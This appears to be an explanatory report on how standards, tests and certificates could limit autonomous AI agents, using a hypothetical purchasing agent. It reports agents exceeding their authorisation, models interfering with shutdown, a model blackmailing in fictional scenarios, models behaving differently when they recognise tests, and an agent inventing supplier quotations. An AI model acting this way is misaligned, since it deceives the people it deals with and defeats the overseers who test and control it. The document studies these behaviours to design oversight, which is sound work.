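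Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for example, a player could score points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the designer's true measure than agents trained to maximise the stated reward. But plain imitation did somewhat better than the quantilizers in two of them, including pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The quantilizers clearly beat imitation only in a task with a hopping robot, and only at *q* = 0.01.

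A quantilizer could also answer Armstrong's objection. Buyers rarely hand a purchase to an unlimited optimiser, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would do so at most ten times as often. MIRI similarly argues that maximising can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize.

How to train a quantilizer remains an open problem, according to one researcher's 2026 comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. A rough substitute is to have a trusted model draft ten plans independently and use the best one. The agent can only choose a plan that the model has drafted, so no plan is more than ten times as likely to be used as it was to appear in a single draft, which is the same bound as *q* = 0.1. The difficulty is finding a model whose ordinary drafts can be trusted.

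### Aspirations instead of maximums

Another approach changes the goal itself. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent that has a range of acceptable results, called an aspiration, instead of something to maximise. In one example, the aspiration is to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. For the purchasing agent, it might be to buy exactly 200 monitors for no more than $30,000.

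A total of $28,000 is then no better than $29,000, so the agent gains nothing by inventing a quotation to lower the price. The upper limit on quantity means that an order for 214 monitors misses the goal, whereas an ordinary satisficer with a target of "at least 200" would have accepted it.

At each step of the algorithm, the agent first calculates which results it could still achieve after each possible action. It then chooses an action, sometimes at random from a suitable mixture, and works out what the later steps must contribute for the total to stay within the aspiration. Several actions usually qualify, so Dima and colleagues use safety criteria to choose among them. For example, the agent might favour actions that resemble what people normally do, or avoid situations in which a malfunction could cause great disorder. They recommend against maximising these criteria, since that can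 have unintended consequences of its own.

The guarantee covers only averages, so an agent could meet a target of 200 monitors with equal chances of delivering none and delivering 400. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring plans whose results vary little, or stating the aspiration as probabilities. For example, the company could ask for at least a 0.9 chance of having 200 monitors on Friday and at most a 0.001 chance of a false statement to a supplier.

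To calculate those chances, the agent would need a complete model of its surroundings, with every possible situation and the probability that each action leads to it. Nobody has such a model of four suppliers' sales departments. Dima and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which agents learned what they needed without one, but only for goals with a single measure. For now, the form of the goal is more useful for a standard, because a purchase order can state a minimum and maximum for quantity, price and delivery date.

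### Five purchases under the draft

The company can check its draft against things its agent has done or might do:

| Conduct | Clause that applies | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Orders 214 monitors for $29,960 | Acquisition ban | The agent could describe 14 monitors as necessary spares, unless the request says "exactly 200" |
| Reserves stock with three suppliers | Acquisition ban | The extra reservations do make delivery more likely |
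| Haggles for two days after a good offer | Stopping rule | The agent could avoid receiving anything that counts as an offer |
| Accepts a three-year commitment | Resource cap, if it counts future spending; the added ban on restrictive terms | People may disagree about which terms restrict the company |
| Invents a rival quotation before any good offer arrives | None | |

The invented quotation costs nothing, acquires nothing and uses an authorised email account, so it needs its own clause, such as the rule against citing quotations that the agent has not received. An assessor can check that rule by comparing the agent's emails with its inbox, but it covers only one kind of lie. The agent could still falsely claim that the company was about to close the budget. A ban on all false statements would cover this too, and OpenAI already prohibits deception unless the instructions authorise it.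 To enforce such a ban, however, somebody would have to find out whether each statement was true.

Agents also break written limits. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. They left the unauthorised actions technically possible, because an agent that can delete a file does not necessarily have permission to do so. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Setting the models to reason for longer made almost no difference (19.1%, compared with 19.3% at low effort). Agents also overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than under malicious instructions (23.5% compared with 17.6%), so better defences against hijacking would not solve the problem.

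Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Consulting may not be the cause, since an agent that asks questions may be more careful in other ways. Requiring it still adds little work, provided the questions are few enough for the manager to read. The company could have its agent ask only when no clause clearly permits what it is about to do, for example when a supplier offers a discount in return for a public recommendation.

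## Testing and certifying an agent's level and limits

Suppose a vendor tells the company that its purchasing agent works at level 4 and obeys the stopping rule in the company's draft. The two claims need different evidence. An assessor can learn a good deal about the autonomy level from the agent's design, because the level describes how the developers set up the agent to involve people. The stopping rule concerns what the agent does over thousands of purchases, so the assessor has to watch a large number of them.

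### Why benchmarks do not measure autonomy

Developers usually evaluate agents with capability benchmarks. Feng and colleagues mention OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in desktop and web applications, and TheAgentCompany, a set of 175 tasks that employees of a software company might do. The score is typically the share of tasks the agent completes. A better model might raise the purchasing agent's score from 60% to 90%, but its autonomy would stay the same because a manager would still have to approve every order. Lassiter and Bent found that the nine agent benchmarks combined in one leaderboard measure specific capabilities, such as solving competitive programming problems, and not autonomy or the other dimensions of being an agent.

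One popular measure, which sounds closer to autonomy, describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The five hours are the person's time, not how long the model works alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* points out that METR's setting also had no human interaction, so nobody could have approved or interrupted the model's actions.

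### Reading the code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues assessed the autonomy of ten applications by reading their code, without running any agents. The applications were built with AutoGen, free software for assembling agents, and each was scored as lower, middle or higher on five attributes.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Main evidence in the code |
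|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code it writes | Whether code execution is switched off |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing | Full access to the internet and the host computer | Whether the code runs in an isolated container |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | No limit on exchanges between agents | A maximum number of rounds |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | The setting for human input |
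| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | Logging and display functions |

Eight of the ten applications scored "higher" on actions, and seven scored "higher" on the human in the loop. Three researchers scored them, and their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed fairly well about orchestration (0.67) but poorly about actions (0.30), because developers can add tools that do not appear in AutoGen's standard settings. This is a serious weakness because buyers would most want to know what an agent can do.

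Most of the developers kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, so a standard that set cautious defaults for software like AutoGen could affect many agents at once. However, one of the ten applications consistently overrode the default of running code in an isolated container.

An inspector could find the line in the purchasing agent's code that holds any order above $5,000, but could learn less from the code about how much that line matters. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several searches is more autonomous than one that needs it for every mouse click, and conclude that the answer may depend on which actions need approval. Code also does not show what the model will write to a supplier.

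### Measuring agents in use

To study what people let agents do in practice, Anthropic timed each "turn" in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from about 25 minutes in early October 2025 to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

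Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents for risk and autonomy, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Trading cryptocurrency averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

These figures have errors in both directions. Claude sometimes judged that a person was involved when no one was, and Anthropic could not see whether someone at the customer's company reviewed the work later. It also could not tell whether a trade was real or part of a test. The ratings are more useful for comparing kinds of work than for assigning a level to one agent.

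The method captures how people use an agent, which the code doesn't show. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, so the same product can have different levels with different users. The company's manager might set a $5,000 approval threshold in January and raise it to $20,000 by summer. A certificate based on the January settings would then be out of date. Anthropic has since built on these measures in a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions.

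### Finding the least help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues object that reading code misses the interaction between agent and user. They sketch an alternative, the "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI agent stands by to help:

1. The assessor chooses a pass mark, such as 90% of the tasks, and runs the agent with no user. If it reaches the pass mark, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, the assessor runs it again with a user who only approves or rejects what the agent proposes. An agent that now passes is at level 4.
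3. The user gives more help in each further round, beginning with advice and preferences (level 3), until the agent passes.
4. The assessor uses a log of the user's involvement to settle the level.

An agent at level 1 would need five rounds of testing, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the assessor expects and then increasing or reducing the help the agent gets.

The result can depend heavily on the pass mark. Suppose the purchasing agent places 40 orders a month in its loose configuration, and four of them need approval. With no user, the other 36 (90%) still go through. A pass mark of 90% would put the agent at level 5, and one of 95% at level 4. Yet Feng and colleagues' description of an approver fits it with either pass mark.

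The measurement also ends up depending on the agent's capability. An agent that made mistakes in a third of its orders would fail the first round, and it might need a lot of advice before it passed. The procedure could then place it at level 3 even if its developers had built it to run unattended, which would give it a more reassuring level than a reliable agent would get.

A company that only wants to cap the level could use a simpler test. The company would give the agent tasks that need approval, leave its requests unanswered, and check that it waits. Together with an inspection of the code that holds the orders, this would be decent evidence that the agent does not exceed level 4.

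### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that a third party should certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. The certifier could be a government body such as AISI, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests. If the agent passed, the certificate would be stored with the agent's technical details, where other developers and agents could read it.

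The certificate would apply to one set of specifications, including the model, instructions and tools, and to one operating environment. A change to any of these could invalidate it. The developer would then have to submit the agent again, though the issuer could process minor updates faster.

Such a certificate would help a company whose suppliers use agents, because its purchasing agent could check whether a supplier's agent needs a person's approval before promising a delivery date. The certificate would not establish that the promise was honest, and the level does not specify the stopping rule.

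### A certificate already on sale

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents. The requirements in force in July 2026 accompany AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Of the 51 active requirements, these matter most for a purchasing agent:

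- **B006** calls for safeguards against actions beyond the agent's intended scope and authorised privileges.
- **D003** restricts the agent's use of tools, with measures such as approved functions, rate limits and transaction caps. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplementary control.
- **D004** requires outside experts to test the agent's use of tools at least every three months.
- **C009**, which is optional, covers ways for users to pause, stop or redirect the agent.
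- **E004** requires the vendor to document which changes to the system need approval, and who is accountable for each.

These requirements mainly limit what an agent can access and do. None of them assigns an autonomy level or specifies when an agent should stop looking for a better result. But C012 requires outside testing, at least every three months, for any additional high-risk outputs in the vendor's own list of risks. If a vendor listed "keeps negotiating after an acceptable offer", the testers would have a reason to look for it. This is probably the easiest way today to include in a certificate a limit on how far an agent pursues a goal, although the vendor has to choose to list the behavior.

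*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the certification process from the viewpoint of Schellman, an accredited auditor. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the vendor's controls and help close them. AIUC then tests the agent against attacks and other failures, and an auditor evaluates the evidence. The process takes most organisations four to eight weeks. The certificate is valid for 12 months, as long as the technical tests continue at least quarterly, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

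| | Autonomy certificate (proposed) | AIUC-1 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What it states | The agent's highest autonomy level | That an identified system meets the applicable requirements |
| Evidence | An autonomy case and private tests | An audit of controls and AIUC's technical tests |
| Issuer | A government body, non-profit or company | AIUC |
| When it lapses | When the specifications or environment change | After 12 months, or without quarterly tests |

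In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser objects that the vendor decides which agent the certificate covers and chooses the auditor. The industrial plants in Gujarat also chose their auditors. Another objection is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, whose customers were the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

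AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. This gives AIUC a reason to test properly, but mainly for harms that its policies cover. For example, a supplier who loses an afternoon preparing quotations for an agent that keeps haggling is unlikely to make a claim.

More outside organizations are getting involved in certification. In October 2026 the American accountants' body AICPA announced a joint certification with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). A month later the finance software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A buyer should still follow Zeltser's advice and find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

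### A test plan for the stopping rule

The company's draft requires the agent, within two hours of receiving an offer that meets the request, to accept it, release any reservations and seek no further offers. A tester cannot tell from this clause whether the agent may keep asking other suppliers during the two hours. The plan below assumes that it may not, except for messages sent in the first five minutes, which the agent may have begun before the offer arrived.

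1. Record the exact configuration: the model version, instructions, tools, sub-agents and spending limits.
2. Draw the tasks from the company's past purchases, with their usual mixture of items, quantities and deadlines.
3. Have simulated suppliers reply at unpredictable times, so that an acceptable offer might come first, last or never.
4. Take the results from the mail server, the ordering system and the suppliers' side, and ignore the agent's own account of what it did.
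5. Fix the definition of a breach, the number of trials and the pass mark before the first run.

Some tasks should put the rule under strain:

| Situation | Breach |
|---|---|
| After one supplier's acceptable offer, another hints at a lower price | The agent follows up the hint |
| An acceptable offer arrives while the agent has stock reserved elsewhere | A reservation is still open two hours later |
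| A supplier gives the price and quantity on Monday and the delivery date on Tuesday | The agent sends other suppliers enquiries after Tuesday's message |
| Four sub-agents are negotiating when one of them gets an acceptable offer | Any sub-agent sends another enquiry |
| Suppliers will make a full offer only if the agent asks for one | The agent collects informal prices and never asks |
| No acceptable offer arrives by noon on Thursday | The agent carries on instead of reporting this |

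The company would have to close the loophole about informal prices in its draft before testers could count the fifth situation as a breach. The plan also needs a minimum success rate, because an agent that ignored its inbox all week would seek no further offers and so could pass without buying anything. The company might require the agent to complete 95% of the purchases for which a supplier makes an acceptable offer.

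No international standard yet supplies a method like this. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* covers testing AI systems in general. Singapore proposed a more specific part, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which SC 42 considered at its meeting in April 2026, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). By June a working group had prepared a draft, which covers quality assessment, including red teaming, for generative systems that take text prompts and return text, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*. Its methods might help an assessor judge the agent's emails, but orders and reservations seem to be outside its scope.

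### How many trials are enough

Suppose the agent completes 3,000 simulated purchases without a breach. If its true breach rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

If an agent completes 3,000 trials without a breach, the 95% upper bound on its breach rate is about 0.1%, because a higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. A single breach in those trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%. Even with a clean record, a vendor whose customers run 100,000 purchases a month could still have about 100 breaches a month. To lower the bound to one breach a month, the vendor would need about 300,000 clean trials.

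A hundred breaches a month may be acceptable for a stopping rule, because most would lead to a few unnecessary emails, but probably not for a rule against making false statements to suppliers. A standard should therefore set the number of trials according to the harm one breach could do.

The calculation fails if the trials are not independent. Suppose an assessor writes 30 scenarios and runs each of them 100 times. If the agent always does the same thing in the same scenario, the test amounts to only 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 9.5%. Real agents vary somewhat between runs, so the effective number of trials is somewhere between 30 and 3,000, but the assessor can't estimate it from a record with no breaches. It is safer to write many different scenarios and repeat each only a few times.

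The tasks also have to resemble real purchases. If only 5% of the 3,000 trials gave the agent any reason to continue after a good offer, just 150 would seriously test the rule, and the bound on the breach rate for those would be 2%. An assessor could instead use mostly tasks that give the agent a reason to continue, but the overall breach rate would then be a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Reporting results for the two kinds of task separately solves most of this problem.

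### Evidence on scope and shutdown

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, tested whether models would allow a shutdown. The researchers gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and went on working. Across 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, the rate of interference varied greatly with the model and the prompt. In the worst case, a model interfered in 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

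Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind disputed the suggestion that this was self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they read the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models that had resisted, and concluded that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they told it that allowing the shutdown had priority, it stopped resisting. The same wording also stopped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini from resisting.

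The ambiguity explanation is convincing for those three models in that setting. The behaviour can still do harm, since most instructions that companies write are ambiguous somewhere. For an assessor, interfering with a stop is a breach whatever the reason, but the reason affects the remedy. If ambiguity is the cause, the company can add "stopping has priority over completing the purchase" to its draft and test the agent with that wording. If some models resist for another reason, a clearer clause may work in the test and fail in a situation nobody anticipated.

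All these models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Test results of this general kind now affect releases. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned model after it fell short in alignment tests.

### When a model recognises the test

Models can often tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which came from tests. Given one from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the first as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Both people and models found tests of agents easier to recognise than tests of chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*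 says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

Whether a model can recognise a test matters only if it behaves differently when it does. In fictional scenarios that Anthropic reported in 2025, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. Anthropic did not control which the model wrote, so this is a correlation. The belief may have changed the behaviour, or the details that made some runs seem real may also have made blackmail more attractive.

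Stronger evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), in which Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Across more than 180 simulated environments, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% after the training. But the researchers found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being evaluated, and could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

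An agent that can recognise tests can invalidate the calculation for the stopping rule. Suppose it breaks the rule in 1% of the purchases it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 99% of the test purchases, only about 30 of the 3,000 trials could show a violation, and there is about a 74% chance that none will. In real use, the agent would then break the rule about 1,000 times a month, ten times the calculated upper bound.

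### Is conduct all a standard needs?

One response is that a standard should deal only with what agents do. A company lets its buyers place orders without inspecting their motives, and UN Regulation No. 157 sets maximum speeds and warning times regardless of the objectives of the car's software. AIUC similarly told the Financial Stability Board that oversight should rely on records of execution, such as inputs, tool use, approvals and their consequences, and treat a model's written reasoning only as an unverified explanation.

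Others argue that good conduct in a test cannot establish how an agent will behave elsewhere. Two agents might both stop after the first acceptable offer in every trial, one because it has no use for a better price and the other because it has learned that testers penalise haggling. Only their behaviour outside the test would distinguish them. On this view, an assessor who knows nothing about an agent's internal goals has no good reason to assume that the result will hold in new conditions.

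In a similar case in the car industry, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed this. Researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads and found it far dirtier. The case supports the second side's complaint about tests, but the remedy was still to measure how the cars performed, on the road instead of in the laboratory.

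The company can also track breaches in real use, because its mail server and ordering system record real purchases as well as simulated ones. A year of 480 orders without a breach would only put an upper bound of about 0.6% on the breach rate, but a vendor with 100,000 purchases a month would have more data after a day than the whole test provided. The company could require the agent's breach rate in real use to stay close to its rate in the test, and treat a large gap as a reason to suspend the certificate.

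The weakness of this approach is that it counts breaches only after they have harmed someone. For a purchasing agent that haggles too long, learning from the first hundred cases is tolerable, and I see little need for the standard to mention internal goals. But if an agent's first serious breach could bankrupt the company, measuring breaches in real use comes too late, and evidence about why the agent behaves well in tests is much more valuable.

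### What interpretability can add

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It cannot yet reliably list a model's goals, but it can help check whether a test result depends on the model recognising that it is being tested.

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write a certain kind of note in its code only when it thought someone was evaluating it. They then altered the model's internal activity to suppress its recognition of tests, and it behaved as it would in real use even when the prompt indicated a test. Because the researchers had trained in the difference themselves, they knew how the model should behave in real use, which nobody knows for a commercial model. Anthropic used a similar technique on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025 and found that some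 kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to look for, and three successes on one model are too few to estimate an error rate.

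A standard could already include the first kind of check. The model's developer would run the stopping-rule trials twice, once normally and once with test recognition suppressed, and report both breach rates. A large difference would suggest that the normal result is too optimistic. A small difference would be less conclusive, because the suppression might have failed. The agent's buyer usually has no access to the model's internals, so it would have to rely on the developer or on an assessor to whom the developer gives access.

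### Changes that void a result

A test result applies to the configuration that the assessor tested. AIUC lists changes that should lead a financial institution to reassess an agent, among them changes to the model, instructions, tools, permissions, memory, delegation and approval thresholds. For the stopping rule, fairly small changes could matter:

| Change | How it could affect the rule | What to repeat |
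|---|---|---|
| The vendor installs a new model | The new model may read the same instructions differently | The whole test |
| A manager adds "always get the best price" to the instructions | The agent now has two conflicting instructions | The whole test |
| The agent gains a chat tool for contacting suppliers | It can send enquiries that the mail server does not record | The trials that involve enquiries, after connecting the new log |
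| The agent begins to use a sub-agent for each supplier | The main agent may stop while the sub-agents continue | The trials with delegation and open reservations |

AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment when the institution can show which parts of the system a change leaves unaffected. Showing this is easy for a payment cap but much harder for behaviour that comes from the model, since one added sentence in the instructions can influence everything the agent does. As a compromise, the company could run 300 varied trials after each small change and repeat all 3,000 after a change of model. If the 300 trials produce no breaches, they put an upper bound of about 1% on the breach rate.

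The company also has to know when the agent has changed, because vendors often update models and instructions without telling customers. A quarterly test could come almost three months after an update. The contract should require the vendor to announce changes in advance and let the company stay on the tested version until results for the new one are ready. A certificate could list the version of each component so that the ordering system can refuse orders from an agent whose configuration no longer matches.

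## Getting limits adopted when competitors may not follow

A vendor whose purchasing agent passes the stopping-rule test still has to compete with vendors whose agents have no such rule. A rival's agent might haggle for two days after the first good offer and get the price of a monitor down from $140 to $135. Some buyers will prefer that agent, and the vendor that accepted the limit will lose their business.

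Protocols for connecting agents to other software seldom have this problem. Each supplier that adopts a shared protocol makes it more useful to everyone using it, which helps explain why Anthropic's competitors also support its Model Context Protocol. A vendor that doesn't adopt the protocol mainly harms itself, because its agent can connect to fewer suppliers.

### Two vendors and one stopping rule

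Suppose two vendors sell purchasing agents, and each decides whether to build in the stopping rule. The figures below are invented annual profits, in millions of dollars.

| | B adopts the rule | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the rule** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **A does not** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

The two vendors are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both do better if both adopt the rule than if neither does, perhaps because suppliers who receive too many enquiries stop answering agents. But whatever B does, A earns $1 million more without the rule ($4 million instead of $3 million if B adopts it, and $2 million instead of $1 million if B doesn't). B is in the same position, so both leave the rule out and earn $2 million each.

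A penalty can change the result. Let *p* be the probability that someone catches a vendor without the rule, and *F* the penalty in millions. If the other vendor has adopted the rule, leaving it out is worth 4 − *pF*, compared with 3 for adopting it. If the other has not, the comparison is between 2 − *pF* and 1. In both cases, leaving the rule out stops paying when

*pF* > 1

The penalty has to exceed $2 million if assessors catch half of the offenders, and $10 million if they catch one in ten, which might be more than a small vendor could pay. A limit that is hard to check, such as a ban on invented quotations, therefore needs a much larger penalty than one that is easy to check, such as a payment cap.

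The vendors might also enforce the rule on each other. Suppose each would drop it for good after seeing the other do so. The first to drop it gains $1 million that year and loses $1 million in every later year, so dropping it pays only for a vendor that values next year's profit at less than half of this year's. A firm about to run out of money might well value it that low. The arrangement also weakens as the number of vendors grows, because breaches are harder to notice and newcomers haven't agreed to the rule.

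The argument so far assumes that the limit costs money, but it may not. The company that found itself tied to one supplier for three years would probably pay extra for an agent that stops when it should. If such buyers are worth an extra *b* million a year to a vendor with the rule, the condition becomes *pF* + *b* > 1. If *b* is 0.6, the expected penalty only has to exceed $400,000, and if *b* is above 1, no penalty is needed. But buyers can pay for predictability only if they can recognise it, so the premium depends on the same tests as the penalty. Other buyers want the hardest bargain they can get, and for them *b* is negative.

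### How ships got a load line

British shipping had a similar problem in the nineteenth century. An owner who loaded a ship more heavily earned more from each voyage, but an overloaded ship was more likely to sink. From 1835 Lloyd's Register, which inspected ships for insurers and merchants, recommended how much of the hull should stay above the water, but owners could ignore the advice.

After a long campaign by Samuel Plimsoll, a member of Parliament, an 1876 law required ships to carry a painted load line but let each owner choose where to paint it. Parliament did not take that choice away until 1890. Foreign competitors could still load more deeply until a 1906 law extended the rules to foreign ships using British ports. The government also relaxed the limits for many British ships at about that time. An international convention followed in 1930.

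The load limit on ships eventually held, but only after an outside body set the line and a law applied it to competitors too. Limits on agents are harder to check. Anyone on the quay could see whether a ship's line was under water, but a supplier who receives an enquiry beyond an agent's limit cannot tell what that limit was.

### Ways to make a voluntary limit bind

Procurement is the simplest way to get limits adopted, since a buyer can refuse to buy any agent that lacks a stopping rule. A government department or a supermarket chain has considerable influence over a large vendor, though an office that places 40 orders a month has little. If several large buyers used the same wording for the requirement, a vendor could satisfy all of them with one test.

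The contract can then set a payment for each breach. For example, the vendor might pay the company $500 whenever the agent seeks further offers after accepting one, and give the company the logs it needs to check for breaches. Courts in many countries will not enforce a sum far out of proportion to the buyer's interest, so the company could not set *F* at $10 million. A contract protects only those who sign it. A supplier that wants fewer enquiries would need its own terms, such as a website rule limiting each agent to two quotation requests per day.

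Insurers can charge less for an agent with a tested limit or refuse to cover one without it. American fire insurers did something similar in the 1890s, when they backed the organisation that became Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment. Pressure from insurers works best for losses that lead to claims.

A court can hold a firm liable for omitting a precaution even when nobody in its industry has adopted it. In 1928, two American tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning, and the barges they were towing sank. Few tug operators then supplied radios, but in the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available device. A vendor could likewise lose in court for leaving out a stopping rule that no competitor had adopted. A published standard would make such a case easier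 to bring, because the claimant could use it to show that the precaution was available. But somebody has to discover the harm and think it worth suing over, so *p* may be low.

### Presumption of conformity in the EU

The EU can give a standard legal weight without making it compulsory. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, and the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards that supply the detail. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each published standard against the Act. If the standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

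From then on, authorities presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. A provider may use another method but must then show that it is good enough. Following the standard is therefore the cheaper way to comply, so the presumption works like the premium *b* in the example.

The first standard to get this far is EN 18286, the finished version of the draft on quality management, prEN 18286.

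| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for the AI Act |
| October 2025 | The draft of EN 18286 goes out for public enquiry |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 27 July 2026 | An amendment postponing the high-risk rules enters into force |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 becomes applicable as a harmonised standard |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules begin for stand-alone high-risk systems |
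| 2 August 2028 | The rules begin for high-risk systems built into other products |

The dates for EN 18286 come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the stand-alone rules by 16 months from 2 August 2026, the National Law Review reports. The delay was partly meant to give companies the standards before they had to meet the requirements, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

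CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as part of a wider suite of standards for high-risk systems. The provider of an agent that screens job applicants could use the standard to organise its testing and monitoring, but would still need to work out what effective human oversight means in practice. The presumption of conformity does not apply to the purchasing agent, which is not high-risk.

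### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers of models that take an exceptional amount of computing to train. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and describe in it how they incorporate national and international standards. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

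New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold, also requires a published framework, and allows 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois's similar law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an annual independent audit, which no other state required when Illinois passed the law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

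SB 53 mentions autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. But the definition applies only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. None of the three laws sets an autonomy level or a point at which an ordinary agent must stop pursuing its goal.

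A large developer could still make a stopping rule legally binding by including it in its SB 53 framework, because the state can fine large developers that break their own frameworks. The risk of a fine also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, much as the law of 1876 let shipowners paint the load line wherever it suited them.

The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million per violation under SB 53, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones under the RAISE Act. For a developer just at the $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November, so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes. A single $1 million fine will not deter a developer that gains more than that by breaking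 a rule, even if it is certain to be caught. Fines for repeated violations could add up, and bad publicity might cost more than the fine.

The EU's AI Act goes much further. Breaching most of its high-risk obligations can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum fine rises with revenue for large companies.

### What developers have done voluntarily

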